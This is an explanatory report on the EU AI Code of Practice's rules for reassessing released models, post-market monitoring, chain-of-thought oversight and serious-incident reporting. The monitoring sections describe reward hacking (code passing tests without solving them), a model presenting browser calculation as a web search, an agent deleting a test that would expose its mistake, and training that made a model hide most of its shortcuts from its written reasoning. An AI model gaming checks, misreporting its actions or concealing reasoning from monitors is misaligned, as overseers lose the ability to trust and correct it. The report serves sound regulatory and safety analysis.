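The Code does not define "material" by a number of points on a test or a percentage of users. The most sensible way to apply the word is to check whether the justification in the Model Report still holds. If a provider released a model because it scored 40% on a hacking test and the higher risk tier began at 60%, a gain of two points probably changes nothing. If the model had scored 59%, the same gain would matter a great deal because it would move the model into the higher tier.

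A silent update, in which the provider changes a model without telling its users, can trigger reassessment like any other update, because the duty depends on the effect of the change. The Code also treats different versions of a model as part of the same model where they contribute to its risk, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by keeping the old name or by changing only the version in its most popular product.

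The Code is harder to apply when a deliberate update has an accidental effect. Suppose a provider retrains a model to be friendlier, and the new version unexpectedly turns out to be much more willing to help with cyber-attacks. If the provider had no grounds for concern beforehand, it would presumably get a "reasonable amount of time" to respond after discovering the problem. A provider could avoid much of this difficulty by making every update a trigger point and running a quick test before releasing it.

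Better scaffolding from a third party can raise a model's risk. The provider must reassess if the improvement undermines its justification, but the rule on testing before release does not apply because the provider did not change the model. If someone publishes software that raises the model's score from 40% to 63%, above the threshold for the higher tier, the justification has clearly failed. The safety margin may already cover a smaller gain.

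It is unclear whether better scaffolding changes a model's capabilities or only brings out existing ones. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed "further elicitation" as a way a model's capabilities could change. The final Code instead gives further training, additional tools and more computing power at run time as examples. A provider could therefore argue that a model with better third-party scaffolding is unchanged and that no six-month update is due. The provider would still have to update the report if the scaffolding showed that its earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

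A large price cut can also make attacks much easier without changing the model. Suppose an attacker has €1,000, each attempt costs €1, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. If the provider cuts the price by 90%, the attacker can afford 10,000 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63%.

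Under the Code, computing power and the number of users can be sources of risk, so a price cut on this scale could count as a material change in the use of the model. But a new price is hard to describe as a "deliberate change to a model", so the provider could probably cut the price first and reassess within a reasonable time, even though it chose the date of the cut and could have tested beforehand. A provider could close this gap by including large price cuts and new free versions among its trigger points.

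Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a provider makes ten updates and each raises the hacking score by one point. Every update would look harmless compared with the one before, because distinguishing a one-point rise from chance in a comparison of two runs would take more than 18,000 independent tasks. Comparing the model with the last full assessment would show a ten-point gain, which a test of 1,000 tasks could easily detect.

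The Code does not specify which of these comparisons to make. Its wording favours the longer one, because the provider must judge whether the justification in its report still holds, and that justification describes the model as it was at the last assessment. The six-month update adds protection for a provider's most capable models, because even immaterial changes prevent the provider from claiming that nothing has changed. Other models lack this protection and depend on the provider's choice of trigger points.

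### The exemption for similarly safe models

A provider may offer dozens of model versions, many of them smaller and cheaper than those it has already assessed. Testing each from scratch would occupy scarce skilled evaluators and teach them very little. The Code therefore has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider need not arrange an outside evaluation before release, give outside researchers the free access that the Code otherwise requires for monitoring, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-month updates are not required either.

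A provider that uses the exemption must still monitor the model and update its report after a material change. The exemption is of little use for a provider's best new model, because that model will normally score higher than any earlier one.

However, the provider may disregard a minor increase in capability over the reference model if it causes no material increase in risk. Model B could therefore be slightly more capable than model A and qualify by comparison with it, and model C could then qualify in the same way by comparison with B. If A scores 40% on a hacking test and each successor gains one percentage point, the tenth successor would score 50% without an outside evaluator having tested any model since A.

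It is unclear whether the Code allows such a chain. A reference model released since the safety chapter appeared must have "completed" the full assessment. If B skipped the outside evaluation because of the exemption, then on a strict reading its assessment was incomplete and it cannot serve as a reference for C. The conditions do not expressly exclude a more generous reading, in which B completed every step that applied to it.

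Even on the generous reading, risk would not necessarily rise without limit. The provider must still compare every model with its risk tiers, which stay the same when it changes the reference model. It must also leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison. But the similarity tests need only be "light-weight" benchmarks, which may miss a dangerous ability that a longer evaluation would find. A chain of comparisons could even begin with a model from before July 2025 that never went through the Code's full assessment. The AI Office could prevent most of any gradual increase in risk by insisting that providers compare each new model with the last one that had a complete evaluation.

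If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference for the models that relied on it, or to complete the work it skipped. This could be slow if model C relied on model B, and B relied on the unsafe model. B might lose its own status as a reference only after the provider had reassessed it, and a new six-month period would then begin for C. The provider would still have to act sooner if it found that the risk from B or C was unacceptable.

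For the exemption, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* counted two models as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have a very similar risk profile, and a provider in doubt could consult the AI Office. The third draft replaced this test with a rule for models derived directly from an assessed model, for example by compressing or fine-tuning it. It warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and requested critical feedback.

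The final version is broader than that rule because the new model no longer has to descend from the reference model, and the provider may disregard minor increases in capability. The third draft already had a looser comparison like this, but only for deciding whether a model needed an outside assessment before release. The final Code also uses it for the six-month updates.

### How the duty changed during drafting

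The drafters changed their minds about fixed intervals. The first draft, published on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), proposed a continuous cycle of risk assessment at set stages, including during deployment, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. In the second draft, the drafters said they wanted clearer milestones than the "generic" word "continuous" provided.

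| Version | Fixed interval for reassessing a released model | Events that require reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | At least every six months | Major changes, such as a serious incident or a flaw in an earlier test |
| Third draft, March 2025 | None | A material change in the "systemic risk landscape" that undermines the case for release |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Six months for a provider's most capable models, with three exceptions | Anything that materially undermines the justification in the Model Report |

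The second draft was also the most precise about how much to test. It suggested, as a preliminary target, that every six months providers rerun all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those relevant to lower tiers. An outsider could have checked compliance fairly easily, but a provider could have met the target by rerunning tests that no longer revealed anything. The drafters later removed numerical indicators from several parts of the Code because providers could satisfy them without serving their purpose.

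In the European Commission's third draft, the drafters dropped the six-month cycle so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work". Many commenters, particularly providers, had complained about paperwork in the related reviews of the Framework and strongly preferred assessments after material changes over assessments at set intervals. Their objection is reasonable when a model has not changed. But under a purely event-driven rule, a provider that isn't looking for changes will find few reasons to reassess.

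The third draft contained one useful safeguard against this. A provider that reviewed the situation and concluded that nothing material had changed would have had to explain why in its updated report. The final Code has no such requirement, so if a provider decides that no update is necessary, the AI Office may never learn of the decision unless it requests the provider's records.

The final Code brought back the six-month interval for the most capable models and required providers to assess deliberate material changes before release. It also restored the full check on whether a company had followed its own Framework, which the drafters had removed from the third draft to reduce the burden. This compromise concentrates regular work on the models most likely to pose new dangers.

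The Code can also go out of date. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the Commission review and update the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### What providers do

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard went "far beyond current industry practices". Outsiders cannot easily tell how far companies have since moved towards it, because signatories need publish only summaries of their Frameworks, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company's choices are visible mainly in the safety policies it publishes voluntarily. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample Framework that any company may copy, with sections on timing, similarly safe models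 and updates to Model Reports.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly relied on events to trigger reassessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applied again to an existing model when a significant change, such as allowing users to fine-tune it, meant the earlier reports no longer reasonably fitted it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. These conditions resemble the Code's rule on material changes and give the company similar freedom to decide what is significant.

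Anthropic has more experience with fixed intervals. Its first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. According to its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months in October 2024. It explained that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

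This is some evidence that very short intervals can make tests worse, though it comes from the company that missed the deadline and benefited from relaxing it. The episode also shows an advantage of fixed dates, since people outside the company can easily see that a test was three days late but not that the company overlooked a material change.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including those that have not changed. Each report must describe the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication and discuss any notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The policy is stricter on timing than the Code, which requires regular updates only for the most capable models and allows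 several exceptions.

In other respects, the policy covers less than the Code. Its minimum list of threats includes chemical and biological weapons, dangerous behaviour by misaligned models and the automation of research. It has no separate entry for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the Code must assess. Under the policy, Anthropic can also analyse similar models together and does not have to run new tests of every model for each report. Anthropic says it will meet any further regulatory requirements through separate documents, so these gaps are not evidence that it is breaching the Code.

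Published reassessments of models already on the market are harder to find than reports on new ones. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, but it did so because the model was new and more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come closer to what the Code requires, because in them the company reassesses models it released earlier.

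Between those reports, Anthropic's policy requires an extra public analysis in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish. A filter failure like Heron's falls under neither rule. Anthropic could repair the filter immediately but wait until the next Risk Report, up to six months later, to publish its account of the failure.

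## Monitoring a model in use: what it can and cannot show

A provider can't respond to a broken filter or a dangerous new use without knowing about it. The Code therefore requires post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model from its release until it leaves the market. On 31 July 2026, after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

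### What Measure 3.5 requires

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a provider monitors its model to decide whether the risk from the model may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The provider must also use its best efforts to gather information for its Framework's forecasts of when its models will reach higher risk tiers. If it builds the model into its own products, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give outside evaluators access to the model.

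Monitoring examines what has already happened, usually across many users, and helps the provider decide whether its assessment is still right. Filtering, which the Code lists among the safety mitigations in Measure 5.1, checks a request or an answer as it passes and can block it. The same software can do both, but a filter's records are a poor guide to its failures, because it has usually classed the attacks it let through as harmless. In the Heron example, the company could search its stored conversations for earlier uses of the prompt that got past its filters.

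The AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for a separate duty in Article 72, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Chapter 9 Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* lists this duty and the supervision of general-purpose model providers in different sections of the Act. The maker of the ranking software would check whether it still ranked applicants accurately, while the provider of the underlying model would check, for example, whether the model had become more useful to hackers. A company that makes both the software and the model has both duties.

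Samwald and colleagues list eleven examples of monitoring methods, which fall into four groups according to what the provider observes.

| What the provider observes | Example methods in the Code |
|---|---|
| Reports from users and other people | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; bug bounties (payments for finding flaws); regular talks with affected groups |
| Its own logs | Privacy-preserving analysis of inputs, outputs and metadata; records of broken usage rules and the incidents that follow |
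| The public internet and outside research | Searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; community tests and leaderboards; joint studies with academics, civil society or regulators |
| The model's reasoning | Checks on reasoning that outsiders cannot see |

A provider must take these examples into account but need not use them all. Relying on only one group would be unwise. Users will report a model that insults them or deletes their files, but a fraudster has no reason to report one that writes good scam messages. The victim may complain, but probably won't know which model wrote the messages. Logs can show the fraudster's requests but not whether anyone lost money, which the provider may learn only from the police, the press or another company.

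### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

Staff cannot read millions of conversations a day, and most users would not want them to. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses AI models to summarise and sort conversations so that analysts see only groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A model notes certain features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
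2. Software converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and sorts neighbouring descriptions into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details. A further check removes any cluster whose summary still contains them.
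5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can search and sort by features such as growth or the share of requests that the model refused.

Clio has an advantage over tests written before release because analysts don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic ran it when launching new features and before major world events, when unexpected uses were most likely. It also compared the clusters with the output of its existing safety classifiers to find harmless topics that the classifiers flagged too often and harmful ones that they missed. One cluster led the company to a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines and that no single conversation would have revealed. Anthropic banned the network.

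Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio at $48.81, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate. When they tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what people mostly use a model for, but much weaker evidence that it can find dangerous use, because the test measured only whether it recognised ordinary topics, and an attacker may disguise a request.

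Clio's privacy protection also makes rare misuse harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. At that minimum, ten conversations in which one person tried to make a nerve agent would be too few to form their own cluster. The system would either discard them or merge them into a bigger cluster about chemistry, where an analyst would probably not notice them.

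### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has since used real conversations to measure how often particular failures occur. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which links tests before release with monitoring afterwards. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and deletes the model's last reply. A new model writes its own reply, and a third model grades it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The company also searches the replies for problems it has not seen before. If it releases the new model, it grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with its forecast.

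OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. A provider could use this error figure to decide how large a safety margin to leave.

The method is most useful when behaviour changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. That assumption works well when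 little has changed, but a provider can't use it to predict new problems.

Some errors were very large. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also changed their method for the GPT-5.4 forecast after the model's release, although they finalized the forecast before looking at the real results.

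The method partly solves the problem of models recognising tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It recognised conventional tests nearly every time.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate because each step depends on what the tools return. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using 120,000 of its employees' sessions with a coding agent. At first, a judge that compared simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the relevant code and a record of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

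According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A model that handles 100 million messages a day could therefore misbehave almost 500 times a day without the method giving a reliable count. The method also starts from what users asked an older model, and those conversations do not contain the new requests people will make if a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

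A provider can turn individual failures into tests too. After incidents with a long-running model it was using internally, OpenAI paused that use and wrote adversarial tests based on what had gone wrong. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The failure does not have to be common, but somebody has to notice it first.

### What the misuse reports contain

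Providers have caught serious misuse by monitoring their models in use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber-attacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

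Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a separate step, the same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A pre-release test might have shown that a model could carry out parts of such an attack, but not that criminals were already running the whole operation this way.

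Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

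OpenAI's reports cover more fraud and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, and finds that attackers mostly added AI to methods they already used. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual prompting and an automated chatbot. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the people behind some fabricated online personas asked ChatGPT to polish their own work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Anyone without access to the logs probably could not have obtained that evidence.

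Google lists monitoring and action against abusive accounts after launch among its safeguards in *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

None of these reports shows how common misuse is. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts are also a selection, because Anthropic included only those with enough detail to analyse. The rise from 33% to 56% may mean that attackers became more dangerous, as Anthropic interprets it. But the figure would also rise if the company got better at spotting advanced attackers, or if advanced attacks left more of the detail needed to include an account. A count of banned accounts likewise rises both when misuse increases and when detection improves.

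A lack of detected cases is even harder to interpret. In the September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and pointed to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well be the explanation, but attackers might also have preferred cheaper models or hidden their work better on the most capable ones. The report gives no numbers that would distinguish between these possibilities.

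### Rare harm and false alarms

To estimate how common misuse is, a provider could run a detector over all conversations with its model or a random sample of them. This works for common behaviour but is very difficult for rare behaviour. Suppose that one conversation in a million is harmful and that a detector catches 99% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100 million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

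The real rate can be much lower than one in a million. Anthropic found four cases in its search of 481 million transcripts, which implies a rate of roughly one in 120 million. At that rate, the same detector would produce about 120,000 false alerts for every real one.

A provider can handle this by reviewing alerts in stages. Suppose it passes every alert to a slower, more capable model that keeps 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

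| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second model | 94 | about 1,000 | 9% |

At five minutes per conversation, a person would need more than 8,300 hours to read all the detector's alerts, but only about 90 hours to read those the second model keeps. Adding the second model also means missing five more real cases, which may be acceptable for spam but not for a biological weapon. For the most serious risks, a provider might reasonably accept many more false alerts at the second stage to miss fewer real cases.

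Real systems have a similar structure. OpenAI describes LASER, a method that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process that starts with detection, moves to an investigation by staff, and ends in a ban. Detection draws on the company's own tools and enforcement team, as well as outside partners and public sources.

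The calculation optimistically assumes that the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. Both may wrongly flag a novelist's detailed scene about a hacker, for example. If they share many such mistakes, the second stage removes far fewer false alerts than the table shows.

Counting alerts per account can help as well. If a harmless user has 100 conversations, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alert, the user has about a 0.015% chance of triggering three or more. Among a million such users, roughly 150 would reach three by chance. An attacker who works with the model for days will usually reach three quickly. But false alerts tend to affect the same people repeatedly, and a professional security tester could easily trigger several a day. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts.

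Staged review finds cases of misuse, but it does not by itself give a good estimate of how many there are. If the detector's true false-alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, it would flag another 100 conversations in every million. A provider that mistook those for harmful ones would estimate the rate of misuse at about 100 times its real level. To measure misuse this rare, the provider would have to investigate the alerts thoroughly and also search a sample of unflagged conversations. Even then, it could miss nearly all the cases its methods were not designed to recognise.

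### Where the provider cannot see

These methods all require access to users' conversations, and the provider of a model that anyone can download sees almost none of them. People run such a model on their own computers and can remove its safeguards. The provider can still follow forums, examine malware and test modified versions that people share publicly. It can also study use of any copy it hosts itself, but this would be a misleading sample, because someone planning a crime has good reason to use a private copy. The provider can therefore learn about some harm after it appears in public, but has little chance of detecting an attack while it is being prepared.

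For models that run only on a provider's servers, the gaps depend on contracts and settings. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, users of Anthropic's programming interface (API) and customers with a zero-retention agreement from their published analysis. Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions have good reasons, but they remove much of the professional and automated use, where a model is most likely to have powerful tools.

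The missing traffic may be no safer. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found no correlation between an attacker's risk level and whether the attacker used a chat window, the API or the coding tool Claude Code. The exclusions apply to these two research projects, and providers do look for abuse elsewhere. For example, Anthropic was able to describe how one of the ShinyHunters operators used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

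A provider that keeps no data for a customer can still run a detector during a conversation and store only the result. But it cannot re-examine past conversations. If researchers discovered a new way past the filters in June, the provider could not check whether that customer's users had exploited it in May.

A provider can lack context about how its model is used in another company's product. Measure 3.5 requires the provider to monitor the model in its own products, but not in other companies' products. If a firm builds a customer-service agent on the model, the firm knows who the users are and what the agent did to their accounts, while the provider may see only fragments of text arriving through one API key. Agreements to share such information, which Samwald and colleagues encourage, seem the obvious remedy, but the firm has commercial and legal reasons to share as little as possible.

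OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation, so each provider may see only steps that look harmless. Outside tips can partly make up for this. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating a large scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. A fraud may be much easier to recognise there than in the chatbot that helped to write the messages.

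### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal an intention that the action alone does not. For example, a coding agent that deletes a test might be doing routine tidying, but if it has just written that the test would expose its mistake, it is trying to deceive the user. Providers often hide the full text from users, which is why the Code lists it as something for the provider to monitor.

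Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. A model may not write down everything that influences it. Developers can also make the written reasoning less informative through training, sometimes unintentionally.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

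According to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to cheating also became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones grew from about 11 to about 46.

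In a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty very probably caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, and the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the effect still matters to anyone who relies on such text, because a fall in reported misbehaviour can mean either that a model behaves better or that less of its misbehaviour appears in the text.

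A provider can reduce this ambiguity by checking reasoning against actions, as Google did when it examined the solutions as well as the text. It should also disclose how it trained the model. The Code requires a Model Report to describe the limits of each safeguard, and gives the example of training on undesirable behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to identify. An accidental penalty like Google's would fit that description.

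Monitoring is also harder when a model can control what it writes. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can shape its written reasoning on request to an unusual degree, but nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Although a plan to cause harm in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, finding no such plan is weak and increasingly unreliable evidence that the model is safe.

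### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Monitoring these conversations can become surveillance, even if the provider's only purpose is safety. Users who think someone may be reading could stop asking about abortion, depression or politics. A large store of conversations also attracts thieves, and a government could demand access to it or press the provider to use its monitoring to find dissidents.

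EU data protection law limits how a provider may monitor a model in use. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data, may collect no more than its purpose requires and must not keep the data longer than necessary. Information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual life has extra protection. These rules still apply under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act gives a provider a serious reason to look for systemic risk, but does not generally permit it to store and search everything users write. The Code therefore refers to "privacy-preserving" analysis of logs.

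Defenders of monitoring argue first that aggregation protects privacy. If analysts see only that several thousand people asked for help with tax forms, they learn little about any one of them. Clio used a broad definition of private information that covered a business with 15 employees as well as a single person. A check of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

That check is encouraging but small. Analysts see clusters, and there were far fewer clusters than conversations. If there were 100 clusters, finding none with private information would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot mathematically guarantee privacy, because Clio produces free text. The check measured accidental leaks, whereas *CLIOPATRA* is about deliberate attempts to extract information. Aggregation still answers most of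 the objection when a provider wants to know how people use a model or how often a common failure occurs.

Clustering is a much weaker answer to privacy concerns when the provider is looking for an attacker, because the provider has to act against particular accounts, as Anthropic did to stop the spam network that Clio revealed. In most investigations, somebody eventually has to read what a suspect wrote, and some innocent people's conversations will be read too. In the example above, staged review reduces the number of innocent conversations read from about 100,000 to about 1,000 in every 100 million, so it protects privacy as well as saving time. Automated systems would still scan all 100 million, so staged review will not reassure people who object to any scanning.

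Deleting conversations quickly limits what a thief or a government can obtain, but it also destroys evidence. The attacker with the stolen API key was active for about three weeks, and a provider that deleted everything after seven days could have reconstructed only the last part of the attack. Samwald and colleagues warn that information leading up to a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the provider knows about it. A sensible compromise is to delete most conversations soon and keep flagged ones for longer, although this fails for attacks that no detector flagged at the time.

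Limits on access are easier to defend because they reduce safety only a little. A provider can let only a few trained people open flagged conversations, require them to state a reason each time, and keep a record that an auditor can inspect. These rules help prevent employees from reading conversations out of curiosity and the provider from gradually using the system for other purposes. They do not bind a government with a court order, and users have to trust that the provider follows the rules.

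Together, the replies justify routine statistical monitoring with aggregated results and closer reading of a few flagged conversations, but not keeping every conversation indefinitely in case it proves useful. A provider that kept them all would still learn nothing from them about copies of a model running on other people's computers.

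## Serious incidents and near misses

A provider sometimes learns that its risk assessment was wrong only when somebody is harmed. The AI Act then requires it to tell the AI Office "without undue delay", for which the Code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days. These rules had their first real test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems while the companies were testing the models. It is still unclear whether the companies had to report the breaches, because lawyers disagree about what counts as a serious incident and whether the Act applies to tests before release.

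### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes any of the following, whether directly or indirectly:

- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights; or
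- serious harm to property or the environment.

Many of these terms are vague or undefined, and DLA Piper notes that industry has complained about this. The Act does not set a euro threshold for "serious" harm to property. "Irreversible" is also a demanding standard. If attackers shut down a power grid for three days and engineers then fully restore it, a company could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible.

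A cyber-attack is on the Act's list only if it causes one of these harms. An attacker who copies a firm's source code, for example, may cause no deaths or disruption. The Code nevertheless sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that includes cyber-attacks and the theft or escape of a model's parameters. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so on a narrow reading the deadline covers only breaches that also cause a harm on the Act's list.

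The broader reading also has good support. The Code provides that it should be interpreted in light of its purpose and the AI Office's guidance, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. However, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that those guidelines are not binding. A signatory would find it awkward to ignore a deadline written for exactly this kind of event, while a provider that never signed could more easily rely on the Act's own list.

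### Applying the definition to a model

The definition was written for AI systems, meaning finished applications, but Article 55 applies it to companies that supply only the underlying model. Suppose a small firm builds a health app on a large provider's model. A user with chest pain asks the app for advice, the app suggests indigestion, and the user dies of a heart attack that night. The hospital knows the cause of death but has never seen the conversation, and the firm, which has the conversation, doesn't know that the user died. The model provider may have a few lines of text sent through the firm's account, or nothing if the firm's contract rules out storage.

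Even with all the evidence in one place, the cause may be uncertain. The user might have ignored the pain anyway, or the firm might have removed a warning that the model would normally give. The words "directly or indirectly" cover long chains of events, but the Act doesn't specify how long a chain can be.

Statistics may reveal harm that cannot be proved from any single case. Suppose 100,000 users a year ask an app about chest pain and 200 of them die within a week, when only 190 would have died without the app. The app is responsible for ten extra deaths, but the records may not show which ten. To detect the excess, the provider would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use the app, which would require medical data it does not have.

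The Code partly solves this problem by requiring less proof. A provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to the harm, even if it cannot yet prove it. It must also look beyond its own logs, for example at police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must tell other companies and users how to report an incident to it or to the authorities.

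These steps gather more evidence, but the provider still has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the same difficulty for high-risk AI systems, questioning how anyone can apply the threshold uniformly. Those systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, for which the European Commission has published draft guidance and a dedicated template.

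### What a provider must report, and when

Article 55 gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm.

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the theft or escape of model parameters | 5 days |
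| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

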